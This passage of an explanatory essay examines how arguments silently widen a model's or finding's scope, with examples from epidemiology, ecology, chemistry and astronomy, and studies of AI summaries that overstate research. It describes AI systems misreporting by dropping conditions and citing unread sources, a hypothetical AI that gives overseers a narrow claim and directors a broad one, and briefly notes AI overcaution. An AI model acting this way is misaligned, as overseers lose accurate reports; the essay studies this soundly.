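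Software may return a prediction for a case outside the model's data without warning the user. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) contrasts two examples from cancer care. If a hospital has never treated tumours in some part of the throat and the model has tumour location as an input, the model cannot make a prediction for patients with such tumours. If the hospital has only treated adults and the model has age as an input, the model may still return a prediction for a 16-year-old. The accuracy of that prediction depends on whether the curve fitted to adults has the right shape for teenagers. The second case is more dangerous because the prediction looks the same to the user as one for an adult.

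*Transportability without positivity* (Zivich, Edwards and colleagues, 2023) tests ways of dealing with a group missing from the trial data. The researchers used a trial that texted people an offer of either a home testing kit for sexually transmitted infections or a visit to a walk-in clinic. They set aside the women's results and tried to estimate the effect for a simulated clinic whose patients were 57% women. Among the men, 53% of those offered the kit got tested within six weeks, against 21% of those offered the walk-in service, a difference of 32 points. Ignoring age, the effect for the whole clinic would be 32 points if women responded as men did, and about 14 if the kit made no difference to women.

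One option is to draw a conclusion only about men, which is sound but doesn't settle what the clinic should offer women. Another is to leave gender out of the analysis, which assumes that the effect is the same for men and women. Zivich and colleagues preferred to add a second model for the women, built from outside knowledge, with a range of plausible values where that knowledge was uncertain. They point out that this assumes less than it seems to, because applying the men's result to everyone is the same as adding a model in which the difference between men and women is exactly zero.

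Their method recovered the right answer when they chose the second model well, and the other two methods did not. But they took the accurate outside information in this test from the women's results they had set aside. The test therefore shows how much accurate outside information would help, but a real clinic would still have to find it.

### Agreement between models

Ecologists often have several simplified models of the same thing but no established theory for determining which simplifications matter. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) proposed comparing models that share a biological assumption but differ in their simplifications, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". The philosopher William Wimsatt later generalized this into the principle of robustness, which holds that we can trust something more if we can reach it in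 several independent ways.

Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, illustrates the method with predators and prey. In the simplest model, the numbers of prey (V) and predators (P) follow

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP

where r is the growth rate of the prey, m the death rate of the predators, a the rate of capture and b the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring. Over time, the prey average m/(ab) and the predators r/a. Now suppose someone sprays a pesticide that kills both. This lowers r and raises m. If r goes from 1.0 to 0.9 and m from 0.5 to 0.6, the average number of predators falls by 10% and the average number of prey rises by 20%. A farmer who sprays against the prey ends up with more of them.

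In this model the two populations also rise and fall in endless regular cycles. Adding a limit on how many prey the land can support removes the cycles, but the pesticide still favours the prey. The pesticide also favours the prey in a model where predators can eat only so much. Unlike the cycles, the pesticide result therefore does not depend on leaving out the limit on prey.

Levins gives an example of a result that fails such a test. A standard equation for population growth implies that species with a high growth rate r have smaller average populations. If outside predators remove a constant fraction p of the population per unit of time, the equation becomes

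dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K − px

where x is the size of the population and K is the largest population the environment can support. The population now settles at K(1 − p/r), which is larger when r is larger. Levins concluded that nobody could assert the original result as a biological fact. Fragile results can still be useful, and Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen (2023) note that they are sometimes more valuable than robust ones. This one identifies predation as something an ecologist has to check before applying the equation.

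In 1993, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that agreement among models is not evidence about the world. As Weisberg presents their argument, a result that all the models imply must be true if we know that at least one of the models is true, but their agreement proves nothing if we know that they are all false or don't know whether any of them is true. Modellers use robustness because all their models contain idealizations, so they normally know that all the models are false.

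Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that a model can be false as a whole and still have a true part. Suppose C stands for the assumptions that all the models share, and V₁, V₂ and so on stand for the simplifications that differ. If C with V₁ implies the result R, C with V₂ implies R, and so on through a list of V's that covers every possibility, then C implies R by itself, and nobody has to believe any particular V. In practice the list is never complete, so the strength of the conclusion depends on how varied the models are. Observation is still needed to establish that C is true.

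This reply works, but it limits what robustness can do. Weisberg accepts that a robust result is conditional. Other things being equal, a general pesticide will favour the prey if predators and prey control each other's numbers in the way the models share. To apply this result to a real field, an ecologist has to show that the animals there control each other's numbers in that way and that nothing else overrides the effect. Robustness doesn't establish that the result applies to the field, but it makes this easier to support because the ecologist no longer needs to know the exact form of the growth curve.

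Harris explains why agreement between models can seem to prove more than it does. If several bathroom scales from different manufacturers all show 300 pounds, you have good reason to believe them, because your weight causes the readings and it would be a strange coincidence if all the scales were faulty in the same way. No such process connects the animals in a field to the solutions of an equation. Harris also finds the claim that R depends on C ambiguous, since it may be about the models or about the world. An author who establishes it for the models and then asserts it of the world has made a level shift. Defenders of robustness concede much of this. Kuorikoski and colleagues agree that modelling without new data does not provide empirical confirmation, and that the causal knowledge it yields was already implicit in the models' main assumptions.

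### Measured boundaries in chemistry

Chemists often predict a property of a molecule, such as how poisonous it is to fish, from descriptors like its size or how readily it dissolves in fat. They fit a formula to molecules they have tested and apply it to new ones. In 2004 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, adopted principles for using such models in regulation. Under these principles, a model should have a defined applicability domain, which is a description of the molecules for which its predictions are supposed to be reliable.

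A common way to define it uses leverage, which measures how far a molecule's descriptors are from those of the tested molecules:

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

The matrix X has a row for each of the n tested molecules and a column for each of the model's p parameters, normally the descriptors plus a constant. The vector x contains the corresponding values for the new molecule. The average leverage of the tested molecules is p/n, and chemists usually treat a prediction as unreliable if the new molecule's leverage, h, is more than three times that average, 3p/n.

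With a single descriptor the formula becomes

h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average among the tested molecules. Suppose a chemist has tested 21 alcohols whose fat solubility, on the usual logarithmic scale, runs from 0 to 4 in equal steps. The cutoff is 3 × 2/21, or about 0.29. A molecule at 4 has a leverage of 0.18, and the cutoff is not reached until about 4.7, so the rule tolerates a little extrapolation.

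Allyl alcohol has a fat solubility of about 0.2 on this scale, very close to that of ordinary propanol, and its leverage of about 0.16 puts it well inside the domain. Yet it is more than a thousand times as poisonous to fish as propanol. Most simple alcohols harm fish through a general narcotic effect that increases with fat solubility, but the fish's enzymes turn allyl alcohol into acrolein, which attacks proteins. In Cartwright and Hardie's terms, fat solubility doesn't play the same causal role here. The leverage calculation can't detect this because its only input is fat solubility.

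A molecule can also have low leverage but lie in a gap between the tested molecules. If half of them have descriptor values near 0 and the other half near 4, leverage is lowest at 2, where the chemist has tested nothing. Measures based on the distance to the nearest tested molecules would detect this gap, but not the problem with allyl alcohol. Leverage is also the same for boiling point as for toxicity if the descriptors are the same, although Parker's argument gives good reason to expect the two domains to differ. Low leverage rules out one way of leaving the domain, but is only weak evidence about the others.

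### Boundaries that nobody knew about

All these methods depend on knowing which differences matter. The transport formula requires the right variable, the policymaker has to know the support factors, and the chemist has to choose descriptors that separate one mechanism from another. *Model Evaluation* (Parker, 2024) lists limited observations of the target and the opacity of some models among the obstacles to judging a model. People often learn which difference they missed only when a prediction fails.

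Newton's theory of gravity is a famous case. In the 1840s, Uranus was not quite where the theory put it. Urbain Le Verrier calculated that an unseen planet could be responsible, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to the position he gave. Mercury's orbit also drifted slightly more than the theory allowed, so Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet near the Sun. Astronomers looked for it for decades without success. In 1915, Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the drift. The extra rotation of the orbit in each revolution, in radians, is

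6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the Sun, c the speed of light, a the orbit's average radius (strictly, half its longest diameter) and e its departure from a circle. For Mercury this adds up to 43 seconds of arc per century, about an eightieth of a degree.

The formula shows that Newton's theory loses accuracy close to a large mass. But it contains the speed of light, which is not in Newton's law of gravity. Astronomers before 1915 could measure the error at Mercury, but they could not calculate from Newton's theory how the error would change for a planet closer to the Sun. Their success with Neptune even led them towards the wrong explanation.

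Someone who relies on such a model can still say which cases people have tested it on, and give reasons to expect the next case to be similar. Le Verrier's proposal also had the merit of being testable, because other astronomers could look for the planet and fail to find it.

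## How an argument's wording hides the change of scope

An overseer won't ask for evidence that a model applies until they notice that the argument depends on this. Small changes of wording can hide the dependence because they don't look like steps in the argument. Most of these changes are common in ordinary summarizing, so an AI system can make them without intending to deceive.

### The missing condition

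An author may state a condition once and later leave it out. For example, the methods section of a report contains the sentence "If the reviewers' misses are independent, 0.1% of serious errors get past all three." In the summary, this becomes "0.1% of serious errors get past all three." Logicians call this mistake *secundum quid*, from a Latin phrase that contrasts what is true in a certain respect with what is true without qualification. *Secundum Quid and the Pragmatics of Arguments* (Macagno, 2022) gives the example of concluding that a doctor is good because the doctor is good as a father.

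The idea comes from Aristotle's *Sophistical Refutations*. As a remedy, Aristotle proposed to compare the conclusion with a statement that contradicts it, and check whether the two could be true in different respects. For example, "Three such reviewers miss one serious error in a thousand" seems to contradict "three such reviewers miss fifty in a thousand", but both can be true if the first is about reviewers who err independently and the second is about reviewers who miss the same errors. The comparison reveals the missing condition, but only if the overseer thinks of the second sentence.

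Modern logicians usually treat *secundum quid* as the misuse of a generalization. *Ignoring Qualifications as a Pragmatic Fallacy* (2022) describes the philosopher Douglas Walton's 1990 analysis, which distinguishes three kinds of generalization. Universal generalizations have no exceptions, inductive ones hold for some share of cases, and presumptive ones hold unless there is reason to think the case is unusual. In Walton's example, someone argues that horse riding is healthy exercise, so Harry Brown should do more of it for his heart condition. The premise is a reasonable presumption, but the argument treats it as universal. "Multiply the miss rates to get the joint miss rate" is also at best a presumption, and reviewers that learned from much the same text are a likely exception.

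Walton and Gordon's *Jumping to a Conclusion* discusses the argument that most dogs are friendly, so it is safe to pet the little dog coming towards us. If the dog looks like a pit bull and the arguer believes pit bulls are dangerous, the arguer has ignored evidence. If nobody knows anything about the dog, the arguer has made the milder mistake of not allowing for exceptions. Walton and Gordon add that when a mistake could do serious harm, it may be reasonable to act on the less plausible hypothesis. An overseer can therefore refuse to rely on the 0.1% without believing that the reviewers share a blind spot.

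Charles Hamblin, whose 1970 book revived the study of fallacies, pointed out that almost any sentence in ordinary language leaves some qualifications unstated. People who hear that medicines are good understand that they are good for the sick. But few readers of "the process misses 0.1% of serious errors" would add "if the misses are independent". They would take the sentence to be about the process the company is going to use.

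### Changes of tense, quantity and likelihood

"In the trial, patients who took statins had fewer cardiovascular events" is a finding about particular people. "Statins reduce cardiovascular events" is a generic, an unquantified statement about a whole class, and it omits the trial's patients, doses and length. Macagno lists an old version of this change, in which someone concludes that a man tells lies because he told one yesterday. AI systems often make the same change when they summarize research.

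Generics are also hard to refute because they tolerate exceptions. "Ducks lay eggs" is true even though male ducks don't. A critic who finds a group of patients that statins don't help has not refuted the generic "statins help", and a doctor may still apply it to someone in that group.

A small change of wording can turn an average into a claim about every case. "Each reviewer catches 90% of serious errors" easily becomes "Each reviewer has a 90% chance of catching any serious error." If the reviewers share the 5% blind spot, each catches none of those errors and about 95% of the others, so the 90% chance doesn't apply to any individual error. The argument for 0.1% depends heavily on this change. If each reviewer did have a 10% chance of missing any given error, then reviewers who worked separately would err independently, and multiplying their chances of missing it would be correct.

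Something possible in a model can become something likely in the world. "Under some of our assumptions, hospitals run out of beds" becomes "Hospitals will probably run out of beds." A count of simulations can make this look justified. Suppose a team runs an epidemic model 1,000 times, half with a high transmission rate and half with a low one. Hospitals run out of beds in all 500 runs at the high rate and in 200 at the low rate, so they run out in 70% of the simulations. If other evidence gives the high rate only a 10% chance of being correct, the probability that hospitals run out is

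0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 40% = 46%.

The 70% partly reflects the team's decision to give each rate the same number of runs.

### Technical terms in their everyday sense

Economists often call people rational if their preferences are consistent, even if they consistently prefer losing money to making it. "The traders in this model are rational" can then become "Traders are rational, so they will not panic", although people with consistent preferences can still panic. Likewise, "The system met our safety criterion" may mean that an AI system gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of 500 test prompts, but "The system is safe" suggests much more than that.

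In *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, the philosopher Shackel demonstrates a simple check on a passage in which Michel Foucault makes striking claims about truth and power. Foucault defines "truth" as a system of procedures for producing statements, and Shackel substitutes that definition wherever the word occurs. The passage then becomes a set of fairly mundane remarks about institutions.

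An overseer can also replace "safe" with its definition in "The system is safe, so the company can release it." The sentence becomes "The system gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of 500 test prompts, so the company can release it", which raises the question of how the system will answer other prompts. This check requires a definition, which a report may not give. Most technical terms have respectable uses, and a reader can misunderstand them without anyone intending it, although Shackel accuses his targets of trickery.

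### The three-reviewers report, sentence by sentence

In ordinary report prose, the argument about the three reviewers might read like this:

> (1) In testing, each of the three AI reviewers missed 10% of serious errors. (2) The reviewers come from different developers and work independently. (3) If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss the same error is 0.1%. (4) The review process therefore misses only one serious error in a thousand. (5) So the company can safely rely on research that has passed review.

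1. This is a past-tense finding about an average. It is true, and it leaves open whether some kinds of error are much harder to catch than others.
2. "Independently" has its everyday sense here, that the reviewers work separately, and not the statistical sense that the calculation needs.
3. The author states the assumption, and the figure is correct under it. Because "independently" has just appeared as a fact about the reviewers, "assuming independent misses" sounds like a reminder of something the author has already established.
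4. **The independence assumption disappears here.** The subject changes from a calculation to the company's review process, and the condition is gone. "Therefore" is justified only if these reviewers' misses are close to independent, and the paragraph contains no evidence for that.
5. "This level of protection" treats the 0.1% as settled. The author has also switched questions, from the share of errors that get through to whether the company can rely on the research.

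The fourth sentence could include the untested assumption and be hardly any harder to read: "If the misses are close to independent, which we have not tested, the process misses about one serious error in a thousand; if they overlap completely, it misses one in ten." The recommendation in the fifth sentence would then need its own argument.

### Retreating to the narrow claim

Suppose the overseer objects to the 0.1%, and the AI system replies that the figure was always conditional on independence. The next day it tells the company's directors that the process misses one error in a thousand. Shackel named this pattern after the motte-and-bailey castle. The bailey is the pleasant land where people want to live, and the motte is a cramped stone tower they can defend. People retreat to the motte when attackers come and return to the bailey when the attackers give up. Slate Star Codex's post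 *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014) helped popularize the idea. Its example is "reality is socially constructed", which is uncontroversial if it means that people see the world through their society's categories, but much more exciting and harder to defend if it means that no world exists independently of us.

Shackel later clarified on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics that a motte-and-bailey doctrine is a set of claims, not a fallacy, though it makes fallacies easier to commit. The crudest is "Motte, therefore Bailey", in which someone uses an argument for the modest claim as though it supported the ambitious one. The step from the third to the fourth sentence of the three-reviewers report has this form.

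He also noted that different people may defend different parts of a doctrine. If one AI system writes a report's summary and another answers the overseer's questions, the first can make the broad claim and the second the narrow one. Neither would contradict itself, so checking each system's output for consistency would find nothing wrong.

Narrowing a claim in response to criticism is usually good. It becomes a problem if the author leaves the broad claim uncorrected elsewhere, so an overseer who receives the narrow version should also ask for a corrected summary. Shackel calls the diagnosis "invariably fatal" to a doctrine, which seems too strong. The company might measure how often its reviewers miss the same problem and find that their misses are close to independent. The broad claim would then be true, even though the original argument didn't support it.

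### Chameleon models and the Ricardian vice

Economists have complained about a similar retreat in their own field. Pfleiderer's *Chameleons* (2020) gives that name to models whose assumptions have a doubtful connection to the real world, but whose conclusions people apply to the economy too uncritically. Foss's *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (2014) quotes an early version of Pfleiderer's account of how this happens. An economist, Q, builds a "bookshelf model" whose terms sound like parts of the real economy and whose assumptions are not absurd enough to dismiss. Q may only want to find out what follows from the assumptions. Others then write "Q shows that X" as shorthand for "Q shows that X follows from these assumptions", and some readers begin to treat X as a plausible claim about the economy. If a sceptic questions the assumptions, X's defenders reply that every model has unrealistic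 ones, or that X deserves to be taken seriously until a test refutes it.

One of Pfleiderer's examples is a paper by Harry DeAngelo and René Stulz called *Why High Leverage Is Optimal for Banks*. A bank with high leverage funds itself mostly with debt, such as deposits. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators were debating whether banks should have to use more of their shareholders' money instead. The paper's model leaves out taxes, deposit insurance and conflicts of interest. High leverage is best in that model because customers value deposits as a safe and convenient place to keep money. DeAngelo and Stulz disclosed what they had left out, but their title is a generic statement about banks. Two of the omitted factors, deposit insurance and conflicts of interest, are among the main reasons to worry that real banks borrow too much.

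Pfleiderer wants economists to check a model's assumptions against what they know about the world before they test it or use it for policy. Hatcher and Minford (2023), in *Chameleon models in economics*, reply that economists should test such models rigorously instead of rejecting them in advance. This is good advice when there is time to run the test before acting. But a regulator preparing for a rare kind of crisis, or an overseer deciding whether to release a new AI system, often can't wait for the data and may have little to examine besides the assumptions. mathbabe's *Chameleon models* (2014) sensibly argues that assumptions matter more as the stakes rise.

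The complaint is much older than the name "chameleon". In his *History of Economic Analysis* (1954), Joseph Schumpeter described the "Ricardian vice", named after the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo. Ricardo held that profits depend on the price of wheat. Schumpeter agreed that this was true on Ricardo's assumptions, but only trivially, because Ricardo had held fixed everything else that profits could depend on. The vice was to apply such results directly to practical problems, as Ricardo did when he argued against Britain's restrictions on imported grain. Schumpeter was criticizing an economist who trusted his model too much. Pfleiderer also describes defenders who treat a model as a thought exercise when someone questions it and as a guide to policy otherwise.

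People can also use a model to set policy without doing much to justify it. The statistician Stark (2023) writes in *Pay no attention to the model behind the curtain* that people use some models because they are convenient, customary or familiar, even when the phenomena obviously violate the models' assumptions.

### A dispute about puzzles and reasoning

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The study used four kinds of puzzle that can be made larger without changing the rules. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

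The language models solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that point they began to write less reasoning, although the length limit allowed more. Giving them a solution method in the prompt made no difference.

"The Illusion of Thinking" reports results on only four puzzles, but its conclusion suggests that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". The limitations section, which comes afterwards, describes the puzzles as "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks". Shojaee and colleagues hedged the broad claim and disclosed the narrow scope, but many readers took the paper as a verdict on whether language models can reason. In a newspaper article, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, cited their failures on large Tower of Hanoi puzzles as evidence of fundamental limits.

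A researcher who reran the Tower of Hanoi test soon published a long reply. From nine disks upwards, one of the language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote that the full list of moves would be too long, gave the correct general method, and then gave a wrong answer in the required format. Fifteen disks require 32,767 moves. Even at three tokens (word fragments) per move, listing them takes about 98,000 tokens, and the experiment allowed 64,000. In the River Crossing puzzle, where pairs of people cross a river under restrictions on who may be left together, the larger versions had no solution, because six or more pairs cannot get across with a boat that holds three.

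A sudden collapse is also less surprising because the scoring treats one wrong move as complete failure. A solver that gets each move right 99% of the time would complete the three-disk puzzle on 93% of attempts, the eight-disk puzzle on about 8%, and the ten-disk puzzle on roughly one attempt in 29,000. Its score would fall almost to zero even though it was no more likely to get any single move wrong.

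The reply also argued that the broad conclusion would not follow even if the experiment had no flaws. A person who can't write out a thousand moves without a mistake can still reason, and the language models could write a short program that solved the puzzle.

These objections do not explain every failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet began to fail at eight disks, where the answer has only 255 moves and fits easily. It also failed a River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. The critic examined only two of the four puzzles closely and acknowledged guessing that the other two had similar problems.

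Another response, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), was largely written by Claude Opus, according to its acknowledgements. It reasonably concludes that the puzzle results don't support claims about fundamental limits, but it also treats those results as proof that "models have some awareness of their own context limits". This is a general claim about language models, based on a few systems that broke off long answers to a few puzzles, and "awareness" is a generous description of what they did.

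AI systems have since become far better at reasoning. In July 2025, a month after the paper appeared, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. By late 2026, AI systems were settling research questions in mathematics that had been open for decades. Anyone who took the paper to show that language models were near the limit of their abilities was wrong. Later progress doesn't contradict the paper's narrower finding, which was only that several systems of the time failed to write out long solutions to particular puzzles by hand.

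## How often AI systems overstate scope, and why readers miss it

Language models often broaden research findings when summarizing them. The rate depends on the system, the instructions and how researchers count. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts.

### Summaries that go further than the abstract

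Peters and Chin-Yee used 200 abstracts from leading journals, half of them medical, and 100 full articles on clinical studies. Two people coded the conclusions of each text and each summary as restricted or generalized. A conclusion counted as generalized if it was a generic, stated a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. A third person, who did not know which texts came from language models, coded 100 of them and mostly agreed with the first two.

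For example, one study found that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. It had no effect on their body mass index. The language model LLaMA 3.3 wrote that dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in such patients. This version omits the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo, and adds a claim of safety that the original conclusion did not make.

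Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalized conclusion. The table shows how many summaries of those abstracts did, for each of three ways of asking for a summary.

| Language model | Simple request | "Step by step" request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

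In Peters and Chin-Yee's headline result, the three worst systems overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. These figures are the percentage of summaries with generalized conclusions minus the percentage of abstracts that already had them. DeepSeek at its best scored 46 minus 20, and LLaMA at its worst scored 93 minus 20. The 73% figure understates how thoroughly LLaMA broadened its material, because only 80 of the abstracts had no generalized conclusion to begin with, and LLaMA added one to 73 of those 80 when asked for accuracy.

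Asking the systems not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion across all the systems combined (odds ratio 1.90, 95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest this may resemble how people who try not to think of a pink elephant can't avoid it, but they acknowledge that this is untested. Setting the output's randomness to zero cut the odds by 76%, though users of an ordinary chatbot usually can't change that setting.

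Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. Their list of systems that overgeneralize includes ChatGPT-4.5 but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though, with the simple request, 41 of ChatGPT-4.5's summaries contained a generalized conclusion and 40 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did.

Human experts overgeneralized less than language models when summarizing full articles. Peters and Chin-Yee used human summaries from NEJM Journal Watch, a service that summarizes research for doctors, and found that the odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by language models. The difference in how often such conclusions appeared would be smaller than that. If 30% of the human summaries had contained one, for example, an odds ratio of 4.85 would correspond to about 68% of the language models' summaries, a little over twice as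 many. Journal Watch is also a demanding standard, because specialists write it for other specialists, and a university press office might have done worse.

### Whether a broader summary is a mistake

This study counted any summary that went beyond the scope of the original text as an overgeneralization. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that this measures faithfulness to a text, not distortion of the evidence. Abstracts in elite medical journals are unusually cautious, while the discussion sections of the same articles interpret the results and often go much further. People who read summaries usually want some interpretation too. A summary that changes "participants reported lower anxiety after the intervention" to "the intervention reduces anxiety" counts as an error even if a dozen other trials support the broader statement.

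Peters and Chin-Yee didn't assess whether the broader claims were justified, so Grawitch is right that 73% is not a rate of false statements. But a level shift can also lead to a true conclusion. The dozen other trials may well be in a language model's training data, but unless the summary mentions them, a reader can't tell a well-supported generalization from a dropped condition.

The coding can also miss level shifts, because it takes the original text as the standard. Of the 200 abstracts, 108 already contained a generalized conclusion, so a summary that repeated it counted as faithful. Some of those conclusions probably went too far. *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research* (Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee, 2024) found that about half of the prospective studies published in four top medical journals in 2022 and 2023 generalized beyond the populations they studied. It found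 no evidence that these studies had larger or more nationally diverse samples than the others.

### Research reports by newer systems

Newer systems have replaced all ten of those language models. Grawitch used the study's three prompts to have ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarize the study itself. The summaries did not reliably broaden its claims, but Grawitch describes this check as anecdotal.

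Better evidence on current systems comes from a different task. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) studied the long reports that AI systems write after searching the web. They call a claim "smoothed" if it draws a conclusion from several sources and has some support, but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole warrants. Their definition partly answers Grawitch's objection because it compares a claim with evidence, not just with someone's wording.

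To measure smoothing, the researchers had a language model extract a report's main conclusions. For each conclusion, one AI agent searched the cited documents for support, and another searched them for anything that limited or contradicted it. A language model then scored the conclusion from 1 (not smoothed) to 5. The researchers treat conclusions that score 3 or more as materially misleading.

On four sets of research questions, 23% to 32% of the conclusions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol reached that level, compared with roughly 45% to 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 85% to 93% for Google's Gemini Deep Research. Claude had stayed closest to its sources in the 2025 study, but the tasks and measures differ too much to conclude that it has become worse.

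These percentages are rough. When two people scored 73 of the conclusions, the language model's score was nearly always within one point of the first person's. But that person gave a 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions the model had marked as materially misleading.

Some of the smoothed claims are level shifts. One report recommended that an AI system's protection of its earlier learning should be "soft and probabilistic, not permanently frozen", although its sources included evidence that freezing also works. Another claimed that three techniques for speeding up language models would together keep very large ones fast. Each technique had worked in some setting, but the evidence did not cover all three together. The three-reviewers report made the same kind of mistake.

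The systems often cited documents they hadn't read. On one set of questions, Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and relied on search excerpts for the rest, with a median length of 585 characters. Sonnet 5 opened 2%. The conditions on a finding are often deep in a paper, so an excerpt is unlikely to include them.

Singha Roy and colleagues then tried supplying the full text of the cited documents, adding instructions to match each claim to its evidence, or doing both. For Sonnet 5, the share of materially misleading conclusions fell from 61% to 51% with the documents, 44% with the instructions and 25% with both. For Luna, it fell from 29% to 12% with both. This is more encouraging than the earlier result on asking for accuracy. Telling a system to fit its claims to the evidence may work better than telling it to avoid inaccuracies, and it helps most when the system also has the full documents.

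AI systems can also be too cautious. *CalBrief* (2026), a pilot benchmark with 96 conclusions from 16 small sets of papers, tested whether language models judge the strength of evidence correctly. It reports excessive conservatism, which it attributes mainly to the larger set of strength labels the systems had to choose from.

### How readers interpret a general claim

An overseer may first encounter a finding as one sentence in a summary. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested how different readers interpret such sentences. They recruited 192 laypeople with at most a bachelor's degree and 240 people with higher degrees, most of them in psychology or biomedicine. They also asked ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 the same questions, 50 times each.

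Every participant rated 18 real research conclusions. Some appeared as generics, some in the past tense, and some with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Among other things, participants rated how widely each conclusion applied, on a five-point scale from only the people studied to all people.

Psychologists rated the generics 0.32 points lower on this scale than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points lower. ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points higher than laypeople did and DeepSeek 0.53 points higher, so both AI systems were further from the experts than laypeople were. An AI overseer that interpreted generics this way would start from a more generous reading than a layperson's.

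Putting the findings in the past tense increased the disagreement between experts and laypeople. The gap grew to 0.81 points for psychologists and 0.72 for biomedical researchers. Experts treated the past tense as a strong sign that a result was limited to the people studied, while laypeople still thought it applied widely. Peters and Chin-Yee had recommended that developers have AI systems summarize results in the past tense. That would help an expert reader, but a layperson may need the missing condition stated explicitly.

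The relevant expertise may be narrow. Scientists from other fields, and people with higher degrees in subjects such as the humanities, did not differ significantly from laypeople in their ratings of the generics. These two groups together included only 39 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Still, an overseer with a doctorate in one field shouldn't assume that their training protects them from overreading claims in another.

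The ratings are indirect evidence about level shifts. Respondents saw the sentences without the papers they came from and did not have to look for a missing premise. A high rating might also mean only that the sentence sounded broad. Peters and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the ratings, because respondents rated generics as broader than past-tense claims but slightly less credible.

People were more cautious when asked how a finding should be reported. Of those who chose a wording, 64% preferred "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and only 6% preferred "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the unhedged version 52% of the time, and one of its responses included the explanation that hedging with "might" can "dilute the message".

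Scientists often use generics, even though many of them seem to distrust generics when they read them. In *Generalization bias in science*, Peters, Krauss and Braganza offer a possible explanation. They argue that scientists generalize automatically, often without realizing it, rather than first assessing how far their data generalize, as is usually thought. If so, authors may leave out the applicability premise because they never noticed that they needed one, and asking them to list their assumptions may not reveal it. The argument is based on findings from across the cognitive sciences, not on a direct test of scientists at work.

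AI systems may have learned to overstate scope from scientists' writing. Peters and Chin-Yee consider this likely, since language models pick up other biases from their training text.

### Scoring overstatement inside a paper

In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tried to automate comparing a paper's claims with its evidence. They collected 872 papers submitted to two leading machine-learning conferences, along with their peer reviews. To limit the effect of reviewer disagreement, they kept only papers whose reviewers had all given the same overall score.

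Eight language models identified 10,641 claims in the abstracts and introductions, then searched the rest of each paper for text, tables and figures relevant to each claim. Each model scored how far the claim's wording exceeded this evidence, from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). It scored the claim once with the paper alone and again with each peer review, since the reviewers' criticisms might make the scores more accurate. In the test data, a claim's reference score is the average of all these scores.

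The reviews made little difference: they raised the average score by 0.028, and scores with and without reviews were strongly correlated (0.79). As a check, two researchers with doctoral-level expertise each rated 30 claims. Agreement between people and language models was 0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. James and colleagues call this substantial, but it is slightly below 0.667, the minimum many researchers accept for tentative conclusions.

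They then tested whether a single AI system could predict the reference scores. Their main measure equals 1 if the predictions match exactly. The best systems without special training reached 0.49. Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller system, improved from 0.32 to 0.53 after training on the text of other papers, and to 0.58 when it could also use the figures and tables. Its average error was then 0.15 on the scale from 0 to 1.

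In one example, the trained system's score changed with a claim's wording. James and colleagues wrote several versions of a claim about how a language model's internal representations of sentences move during training, all with the same evidence. The version that began "we formally prove" scored 0.85, because the paper contained observations but no proof. A version that presented the movement as one of several processes scored 0.1.

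This method could probably catch the dropped condition in the three-reviewers report, but it compares a paper only with itself. If the body of that report stated that the reviewers' misses were independent, the summary would match it and might score well. Likewise, a paper that accurately reports experiments on small AI systems can score well even if small systems are a poor guide to large ones.

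The reference scores have a similar limit. James and colleagues removed each of the eight language models in turn and found that the averages barely changed, so no single model dominates them. This doesn't rule out a blind spot that all eight share, because it would remain whichever model was removed. An AI system trained to reproduce the averages would learn the blind spot too.

### What training for approval does to errors

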